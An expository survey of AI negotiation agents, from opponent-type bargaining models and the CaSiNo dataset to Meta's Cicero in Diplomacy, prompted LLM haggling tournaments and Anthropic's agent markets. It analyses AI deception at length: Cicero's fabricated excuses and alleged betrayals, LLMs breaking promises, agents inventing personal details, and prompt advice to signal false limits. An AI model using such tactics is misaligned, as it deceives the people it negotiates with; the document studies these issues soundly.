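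DialoGraph's 21 tactic labels are even less related to whether a statement is true than the original fifteen were. The most common label records first-person singular pronouns, and others record positive words, hedges and mentions of family. "It has always had a screen protector" is labelled as using a certainty word, whether or not the phone ever had a protector.

### Guessing the opponent's type

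Yang and colleagues learned a representation of the other party from data. Their one-step planner depends on a network that takes the opponent's latest sentence and the acts so far, and outputs a probability for each of seven opponent types, from cooperative to most aggressive. Another network uses these probabilities to predict the opponent's next move.

The top guess of an opponent's type was right 69% of the time after six opponent turns, compared with about 14% by chance. The full system reached agreement more often and raised average utility from 0.38 to 0.47. Almost all of the gain in agreement depended on knowing each opponent's true type during training. A version trained without type labels reached agreement in 48% of negotiations, compared with 47% for the agent without an opponent model. Its utility was still 0.44, so most of the gain in utility did not depend on the labels. Yang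 and colleagues had the labels because they built the opponents and assigned each type a rule for changing prices and a set of characteristic words, whereas real buyers and sellers have no such assigned rules or words.

The types describe how readily an opponent gives way, but not how honest it is. A seller with plenty of room to compromise could presumably get better treatment by talking like a stubborn one. The agent took advantage of cooperative opponents. On a fairness scale where 1 is an even split and 0 gives everything to one side, its deals with them averaged 0.03, compared with 0.55 with competitive opponents. Yang and colleagues warn that a mature version might lead to less fair deals with people.

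### Campsite negotiations

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collects 1,030 human dialogues in which two players, acting as campers, divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player receives a random order of priorities, with packages worth 5, 4 or 3 points, and must invent reasons for that order before the negotiation begins. Players' reasons included children, hikes and bonfires, which made the dialogues much richer than those about books and hats.

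Three annotators labelled 396 of the dialogues with nine tactics:

- small talk, empathy and coordination, which means proposing to work together;
- asking about the partner's preferences, or saying that one doesn't need an item;
- claiming a need of one's own or on behalf of others;
- playing down the partner's needs, or appealing to fairness.

The CaSiNo dataset includes a program that checks a message for seven of the tactics, using the three previous messages as context. Training one network on all seven together raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, from 58.5 to 68.3 out of 100. The program detected small talk well (82.6) but did poorly on statements that the speaker doesn't need something (46.2).

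A claim to need food for the children gets the same label whether or not the player has children. A misleading move can also be labelled as cooperative. In one dialogue from Chawla and colleagues' paper, water was the lowest priority for a player who had written beforehand, "We don't drink water that often." When the partner asked for water, the player replied that water was "a little important to us too" and suggested splitting it or getting more food instead. The annotators labelled this as coordination, one of the tactics they class as promoting the common good.

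The statement was arguably true, since each package of water was still worth 3 points. But it could have made giving up all the water later look like a bigger sacrifice than it was. The player ended with two packages of food and all the firewood, worth 22 points, and the partner scored 19. CaSiNo stores both players' priorities, so a researcher could add a label for claims that conflict with them. The dataset has no facts about anyone's family or hiking plans, so a researcher couldn't use it to check the other claims.

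### From numbered codes to written strategies

Bargaining researchers have mostly stopped using these designs, though parts of them survive. He, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the closest recent descendant of the learned codes in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*. Their system learns a set of codes from unlabelled conversations, blends several for each reply, and uses a small adapter to feed the result to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It succeeded in 79.5% of conversations asking for charity donations, compared with 74.5% for a planner with a predefined list of strategies. They tested it on persuasion and emotional support but not bargaining.

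In 2026, researchers more often write the strategy in ordinary words. METRO extracts tactics from transcripts and writes them this way. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) prompts a language model to list five strategies before every message, then state and justify its choice. A developer can read the stated strategy without decoding it, but the same model writes both the strategy and the message, and the prompt alone cannot guarantee that they match.

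*TERMS-Bench* still uses opponent types, but gives them to the simulated negotiators that researchers use to test agents. A program chooses a cue (concede, hold or pressure) based on the negotiator's hidden type and the state of the talks, and a language model words the message to match. The pressure cue calls for urgent phrasing or mention of a deadline. The language model receives the price, the cues and a summary of the talks, but no separate information about a deadline. Such a cue can therefore prompt a false statement, and can also fail to record that one was made.

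Other recent agents have no separate representation of strategy, and researchers look for tactics in their messages afterwards. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) does this for small language models trained on several negotiation games. Reward training on Craigslist bargaining made phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" more common, reaching 13.3% of messages. This count measures how often the agent claims to have reached its limit. To measure how often the claim is false, a researcher would also have to record what the agent accepts afterwards, or what it would have accepted.

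## Cicero: messages generated from planned moves

In the board game Diplomacy, players make promises and then act, so a researcher can check whether they kept their word. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. Anyone who captures 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once. Their agreements are not binding. An army or fleet can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Units of equal strength block each other, so players rarely get far without persuading others to help.

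Meta's program Cicero plays this game in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance. Like the Craigslist agent of He and colleagues, Cicero is modular, but its planner passes its language model a much more detailed code than counter(245). The code consists of complete orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and Cicero carries out its own orders unless its plan changes.

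### Predicting what everyone will do

Cicero starts with a network trained to imitate human players. The network takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations as input, and gives a probability for each set of orders a player might submit. Its training data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations.

A model that only imitates human players is easily fooled. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes a position in which the imitation model, playing England, was 94% likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model's probability of moving to Belgium rose to 85%. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned that correlation. The 2017 agent likewise opened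 its counter-offers with "deal" because of a learned correlation.

Cicero therefore adjusts the predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i, meaning a probability for every available action, that maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score if the others follow the policies π_−i, and τ_i is the imitation model's prediction. The penalty for playing differently from people is the KL divergence between the two, multiplied by λ. The resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to

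τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a) / λ)

where Q_i(a) is the expected score from action a. This is the same form as the look-ahead rule in Yang and colleagues' bargaining agent.

Suppose France has promised not to attack England. The imitation model predicts a 90% chance that France will keep the promise and a 10% chance that it will attack. Keeping the promise would give France an expected score of 0.20, and attacking would give it 0.30, where the maximum is 1 and the average is about 0.14. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 13% if λ is 0.3 and to 76% if λ is 0.03. Since it's unknown how strongly a given player follows convention, Cicero spreads its prediction over six values of λ.

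For its own move, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

u_i(a, π_−i) + 0.003 log τ_i(a)

The conversation affects τ_i, so this formula shows how much a promise affects Cicero's decision. If Cicero were France in the example, breaking the promise would bring a penalty of 0.003 × ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 0.007, and an expected gain of 0.10. Even if the promise made keeping the peace 99 times as likely as attacking, the penalty would be only 0.014. Promises therefore have some weight in Cicero's planning, but a small expected gain is enough to outweigh them.

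The expected scores come from a network trained by self-play, with a similar penalty to keep its play close to human play. The copies that played each other in training exchanged no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero modeled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and not how its messages might affect a relationship later in the game. It therefore did not separately estimate how much trust it would lose by breaking a promise.

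Other players' messages could still change Cicero's plans considerably. In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero expected an attack and used the fleet to attack first.

### From planned orders to a message

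Cicero's language model receives a set of orders called an intent, which contains the orders Cicero plans to submit and those it seeks from the recipient. For the recipient, Cicero picks the action that helps Cicero most among those the person is reasonably likely to take. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recalculates the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest plan when the turn ends.

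To learn how words relate to intents, the language model needed human messages paired with the plans behind them, but the website had stored only the messages and the orders that players eventually submitted. Pairing each message with those orders would have taught the model to lie. If England told France "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked it, the model would have learned to offer support when Cicero planned an attack.

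Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with the orders that its words implied, using the following procedure:

1. For each turn in the human games, they estimated how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next turn. They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
2. They trained an intent model on the remaining turns to predict a player's orders from the conversation and the board.
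3. They cut off each conversation after the message they wanted to label and added a line from each player saying "I've entered those orders." The intent model then predicted the orders.
4. They trained the language model to write the original message when given those predicted orders.

The predictions included the right orders for 97% of the 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, compared with 77% for a simpler version. Discarding the suspicious turns raised the figure from 93% to 97%.

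Under this procedure, England's false offer should get the label "support France into Belgium". The lie stays in the language model's training data but is paired with the plan an honest speaker would have had. Later writers sometimes miss this. For instance, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that the developers excluded deceptive training data, but they did so only for the intent model, which supplies the labels.

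The intents kept messages in line with Cicero's plan fairly well. Two expert players judged messages for 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. They found 93% of the messages generated from intents consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model that was given the board but no intent. The experts were members of the Cicero team and had chosen the positions themselves.

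Several filters then check each message. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they rejected 53% of the messages the language model generated in Cicero's games with people. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned action seem less likely. On a test set, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted their intent.

Because Cicero generates messages from its planned moves, a message to France may reveal a planned attack on France. A further filter is meant to reduce this risk. The program samples eight messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates the score Cicero would get by carrying out its plan. If these scores differ enough, it discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the rest. Like the 2017 agent's rollouts, this filter does not check whether a message is true.

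### Forty games with people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The other players did not know that Cicero was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, more than double its 82 opponents' average of 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Of the nine people with higher averages, six had played only once.

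Comparing Cicero with its opponents makes its lead look slightly larger than it was. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% leaves the other six players with an average of 12.4%. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result over 40 games.

No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as a program, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped Cicero pass as human, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

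### What the honesty measures leave open

Cicero's developers wanted it to be honest partly because they thought honesty would help it win more often. The team wrote on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that honesty is more common and more useful at high levels of play, where players need dependable allies for complicated plans.

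Cicero is designed to write messages that match its plan at the time, but it can change that plan afterwards. For example, a message from Germany can change what Cicero intends to do to England, and Cicero doesn't have to tell England.

Cicero could also withhold its plans. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the program, says that Cicero often stopped writing to players it had decided to act against. He says the language model produced honest messages about the hostile plan and the value filter rejected them all. As published, that filter discards only three messages out of eight, so it couldn't have blocked every message by itself, but the messages also had to pass the other filters.

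On the next turn, Cicero often opened with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that the language model learned this from people, who often say such things after failing to reply. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player, and many players continued to work with Cicero.

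This reason is fabricated. Cicero had received the message and either ignored it or failed to produce an acceptable reply. The intent contains moves for the current and coming turns, so it can't be used to check a claim about why Cicero was silent on the last one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over explanations.

The same gap lets the language model invent a personal life. Players in the training games chatted about their time zones, their internet connections and other games, and Cicero imitated them. To reduce this, the developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but a list of words can't cover every personal detail a model might invent.

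### Did Cicero plan to deceive?

Park and colleagues examined the published game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar" that engaged in premeditated deception. Their examples have different causes, and some support that conclusion more strongly than others.

In the most serious example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England.

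That is a good but not conclusive argument against a changed plan. To keep up with the fast games, the developers used a separate machine for each conversation. The machines worked independently and could lag slightly behind the other conversations, so the one writing to England may have had a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The promise was also conditional, while an intent lists particular orders, so the intent may have had little effect on the promise.

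The most likely explanation is that the planner chose the attack, the language model wrote a reassurance that didn't fit, and the filters let it through. The value filter may have favoured the reassurance because the message would leave England exposed. In that case, the program selected a misleading message for its effect, although the planner never chose to make a false promise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly argues that the filter concealed hostile plans and that Cicero deceived people despite its honest design. The intents behind the messages to England would help settle the matter, but Park and colleagues base their case on the messages.

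A changed plan better explains another example from the same game. Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of a zone between them, and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero broke its commitment, and such reversals are unsurprising because the planner gives promises little weight. Nothing in the example shows that Cicero intended the attack when it made the agreement.

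In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The attack again looks like a changed plan. The language model wrote the explanation without access to the calculation behind the attack, so it could only produce a plausible justification. The stated reason could still happen to be true, because the planner does predict other players' moves.

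In the last example, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. It may have, but the language model is enough to explain the excuse, since people give such excuses and the model learned to write like them.

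The developers defended Cicero before these charges were made. Mike Lewis, who also led the 2017 work, wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. On Reddit, the team said that Cicero might change its mind about a move but "does not intentionally lie". That fairly describes how the planner works, but it doesn't cover the excuses. It is also less reassuring about what people experienced, because an agent that reconsiders its promises after every message and gives them little weight will break them whenever the gain is large enough.

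Some criticism goes too far in the other direction. Bakhtin and colleagues do say that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans, and their supplement discusses the invented personal details, so *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, is wrong to say that the original paper did not mention any misbehaviour. They do not report how often Cicero broke its word to people. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, treats the premeditated betrayals as established and attributes them to "the model", which leaves unclear which part of Cicero produced them.

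A planner without a language model can also mislead people. Zijlstra describes a game against Diplodocus, a program from the same lab that plays a version of Diplomacy without talking. Diplodocus, playing Italy, repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's Austrian ones when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took the orders as an offer of friendship and lowered Austria's defences, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It is unknown whether Diplodocus had planned the attack from the start.

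### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and human players kept their word. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other places. The human players knew that programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games.

To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers trained a parser to turn English messages into formal descriptions of moves. If Germany tells England that it will move to Sweden, or agrees when England suggests it, the parser should extract that order. If Germany's final orders don't include the move, the program counts a broken commitment, whatever Germany intended when it sent the message.

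Measuring persuasion also requires knowing what the listener would otherwise have done. People entered their planned orders before each round of talks, and the researchers took Cicero's from its logged intents. They counted persuasion as successful when a player submitted an order that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan. This count can include players who changed their minds for some other reason.

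| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on persuasion is fairly clear, because people succeeded in persuading each other about twice as often as Cicero succeeded in persuading them, and 81% of the successes the detector reported were correct.

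The comparison of broken commitments is much less reliable. When an expert checked about 4,800 messages, only 20 of the 39 the detector flagged were real cases, and it had missed another eight. False alarms made up about 0.4% of all messages, which is a large part of a rate like 0.76%. The detector also covers only specific moves, so it can't detect a false promise of an alliance.

A per-message rate also favours the player who sends more messages. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and people about 107. Per player per game, the detector found 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people, so on this evidence Cicero broke commitments about as often as the people in the same games.

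The players nevertheless trusted Cicero less. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five among the 2,276 messages that people sent each other. People also labelled their own deliberate lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people.

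### How much the language contributed

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate. Those three used ordinary English in 60 games, could send only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages taken from old games in the last 60. The researchers estimated how the method of communication and the country each copy played affected its final number of supply centres.

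Playing France instead of Russia, the average country, added 2.8 centres. Messages about game actions only, the form of communication with the largest estimated gain, added 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's messages during a game are "garbage" and don't reflect what it does.

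The experiment doesn't support so strong a statement. The 0.2 figure comes from a comparison with random messages, so it doesn't measure what Cicero would lose by staying silent. Copies of Cicero also share a planner, so they may agree on good moves without discussing them, whereas people need more convincing. The low rate of broken commitments also suggests that Cicero's specific promises usually matched its moves.

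In the developers' simulations, however, a version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of those it received scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, below the equal share of 14.3%. Making Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score only to 15.7%, and the difference from the equal share could be due to chance. Communication therefore seems to have helped, though sending more messages added little.

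In these simulations, Cicero played against six programs that imitated people, and scored 35.5% without intents and 32.0% with them. Removing the intents also switched off the filters, so more messages got through. According to the supplement, the imitation programs became friendlier towards anyone who wrote to them often, whatever the messages contained. On Reddit, the team had called intents "critical" to the project, but the evidence that they improved the quality and consistency of the messages is stronger than the evidence that they helped Cicero win.

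For the games with people, the developers compared the orders Cicero would have given before each round of talks with those it gave afterwards. Talking raised the number of coordinated moves, in which one player supported a move that another actually made, from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The people in those games averaged 3.5. Cicero's planning probably accounts for most of its success, while its language helped it arrange some cooperation and pass as an ordinary player. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a direct test of this, in which people would play against a version of Cicero that can send only messages about moves.

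### Diplomacy agents after Cicero

Newer programs often use a general language model to write both the orders and the messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave such models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, with no separate planner or special training. They tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using one copy of GPT-4o to identify promises and another to check them against the next orders.

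The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's rates, which are based on all messages, including those that contain no promise. The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another unit and 60 to 78% of those to join an attack, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. But incompetence may explain much of the pattern, because the models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Keeping a promise of neutrality, by contrast, may require only that a unit stay where it is. With a separate planner, a researcher could compare the promise with the planned order and distinguish a model that never planned to help from one that planned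 to but failed.

Talking does not always help these models win. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the paper's scoring scale when nobody could talk, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. They ran 20 games per model and did not test whether the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar effect in OpenAI's earlier o1, which gave fewer orders and won less territory when negotiation was allowed. DeepSeek-R1's results did not fall significantly.

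*SPIN-Bench* also reports that over 98% of the models' messages matched their stated objectives. The models could still break promises often, because a model can state an objective, write a message that fits it and then submit different orders.

Some researchers have again separated strategy from the rest of the agent. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes COS-PLAY, an agent that draws on a stored collection of strategies. In a published comparison, COS-PLAY went from four supply centres to six by repeating a well-coordinated naval pattern, while GPT-5.4 stayed at five for 13 phases and chose "Secure Balkan Frontier" almost every time. The example concerns moves, so it is evidence about planning, not honesty.

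Others look for the strategy in a model's private notes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy while sending messages and keeping a diary. The paper groups some diary entries under the heading "Machiavellian Self-Reflection". In one of these entries, the model claims to have "successfully managed all other powers", but the methods it lists are accepting a truce, negotiating a non-aggression deal and securing another player's cooperation, which any honest player might do. A diary could reveal that a model already intended to break a promise when making it. But a model can write one plan in its diary and carry out another, whereas Cicero used the same planned orders to generate its messages and, unless the plan changed, to make its moves.

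## Large language models as complete negotiators

The language models that played Diplomacy for Duffy and colleagues had no special training in the game, and developers now build haggling agents in much the same way. They prompt a general language model with its role, its private limit and the rules. The model both chooses the offers and writes the messages, so the agent is end-to-end, like the 2017 agent of Lewis and colleagues.

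The 2017 agent could play only the book, hat and ball game. Its goal was always six integers, so it could not take the price of a television as input. A general language model has already learned from a huge range of text, so a developer can give it a different game by rewriting the prompt.

### From a prompt to an offer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent. Its prompt gives the model a reservation price, a formula for its payoff and a description of the item. The prompt also forbids deals at a loss and lists steps for checking an offer before accepting it. Its bargaining advice includes opening aggressively, using precise numbers and pressure tactics, and making smaller and smaller concessions to signal a limit. A seller can mislead a buyer with this last tactic without saying anything false,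 by shrinking its concessions long before it nears its real limit.

At each turn the model writes a thought that the other side never sees, then issues up to three commands. These commands let it propose a price, accept or reject an offer, send a message, look up past market prices, wait or quit. The talks end after ten rounds if nobody has agreed or quit.

The price is in its own command, so a program can read it without working out whether "$245" in a sentence is an offer. He et al. (2018) got the same benefit from coarse dialogue acts. But here one model writes the thought, the offer and the message, and the design doesn't force them to agree. A seller with a limit of $192 can offer $245 in one command and write in the next that it can't go any lower.

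### Fifteen thousand negotiations between models

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from 2025. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The 25 pairings produced 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. For the other 200 it was below, so the right result was no deal.

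They scored each deal by how much of the available gain each side captured. If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's is b and the price is p, then

seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

and the buyer gets the rest. If a seller would take $200 and a buyer would pay $260, a sale at $245 gives the seller 45/60, or 75%. The table gives average shares where a worthwhile deal was possible. The last two columns count failed talks as zero.

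| Model | Buyer's share, agreed deals | Seller's share, agreed deals | Buyer's share, all talks | Seller's share, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. The reward-trained agents of 2017 and 2018, by contrast, got good prices in the deals they made but drove many people away. The comparison slightly favors o3 because its opponents were all language models, which may put up with more than a person would.

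As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit and then conceded quickly, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. Bergemann and colleagues credit o3's success to this combination, but Gemini 2.5 Pro opened about as modestly as the weaker sellers and still captured 72.6%, apparently by conceding slowly. With only five models, which differ in many other ways, the tournament can't isolate the effect of any one tactic. It does show that conceding quickly is a poor way to buy, since Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got both the smallest share and the fewest deals, at 86.4%.

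Some models also broke the rule against losses. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time, although both had the limit and the checking steps in their prompts. The agent built by He and colleagues could enforce such a limit with a line of code, whereas a prompted model has to keep applying it while its opponent argues. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that negotiated the price of an iPhone down from about $1,000 and bought it for $900, although its user wanted to spend $500.

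### Comparisons with people

*PieArena* tests models on cases adapted from business-school courses, in which a formula assigns a payoff to every possible agreement. It reports that leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same trading game. The language models traded conservatively and earned about as much as the people. The statistical agents earned the most, by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected.

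*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with people and found nearly the opposite. The models took positions at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak, while people adapted to the situation. It is hard to conclude from these results that language models are hard or soft bargainers by nature, because the games differed and the advice in the prompts probably did too.

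In the largest test of prompts, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and revised them over several attempts. The agents then bargained with one another in a range of scenarios. An early version of the paper reports over 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's account of the version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reports more than 180,000, with entrants from over 40 countries. Warm agents tended to do better, and aggressive ones reached an impasse more often. Prompts could differ in many ways at once, so the warm ones may also have contained other good advice. Still, the result suggests that instructions can matter when people put work into them.

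### Markets with real goods

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which such agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's answers became their agent's prompt, and each person got a $100 budget. The agents then posted items and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met and exchanged the goods.

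Anthropic ran the market four times at once, and only one run counted. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare their prices. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

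Across 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In retail price negotiations covered by Stanford HAI, a weaker agent cost the buyer much less, about 2%.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. It makes sense that people didn't notice, because somebody who sells an old ruby for $35 has no way to know that another agent would have got $65.

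Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for those prices. The market consisted of 69 colleagues, most of whom presumably wanted to stay on good terms, so it was a weak test of aggression and could have missed a modest effect.

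The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the agent kept up the act through its sales pitches. Agents also made things up without being asked. While arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, one agent explained a late reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place", although it had no price to gain from the excuse. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. Cicero's made-up excuses for its silences had a similar cause.

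Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. The participants also ranked ten books, which made it possible to check how accurately the agents predicted their preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its participant's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

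According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The company re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Project Swap's agents had too little information about their own side. A negotiator can also lack information about the other side, and three papers from May 2026 examine what language models do when they have that information.

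Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour, interior and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms, drawn at random. The researchers varied who received a ranked list of the other side's priorities: nobody, the buyer, the seller or both. They ran 100 negotiations of each kind with Qwen3-235B and repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1.

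In the Qwen results below, a payoff of 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of a side's ideal deal. The published payoffs appear to exclude failed talks, so the last two columns include them as zeros.

| Who had the list | Buyer, agreed deals | Seller, agreed deals | No deal | Buyer, all talks | Seller, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
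| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

These sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted, although that knowledge should have helped them or, at worst, made no difference. In completed deals, the buyer gained from the seller's knowledge. When failed talks are included, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows.

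The models' private reasoning reflected the information in the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read this reasoning and extract what each agent believed about its partner. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs correctly matched one of the seller's top five priorities, including the direction the seller preferred. Informed sellers reached that level more slowly.

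To see what went wrong afterwards, the researchers measured two things about each new offer. The concession, c, is how far the offer moved towards what the agent thought its partner wanted. The own gain, g, is how far it moved towards the agent's top priorities:

c = Σ max(0, d_f Δ_f)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) Δ_k

Here Δ is the change in a term. Continuous terms, such as price, run from 0 to 1. The direction d_f is +1 if the agent thinks its partner wants more of term f and −1 if it thinks its partner wants less, and θ_k is the agent's own weight on its k-th priority.

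Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and believes the buyer wants a low price and fast delivery. If the seller cuts the price by 0.2 and raises the down payment by 0.1, then c is 0.2 and g is (−0.2 + 0.1)/2, or −0.05. If it instead speeds up delivery by 0.2 and raises the down payment by 0.1, c is still 0.2 but g is +0.05, because the seller has given the buyer something it wanted by conceding on an issue that matters less to the seller.

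The agents rarely made such profitable trades. When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually near zero or negative, and it was lowest when only that agent had the list. Sellers in particular tended to use what they knew about the buyer's wishes to satisfy those wishes.

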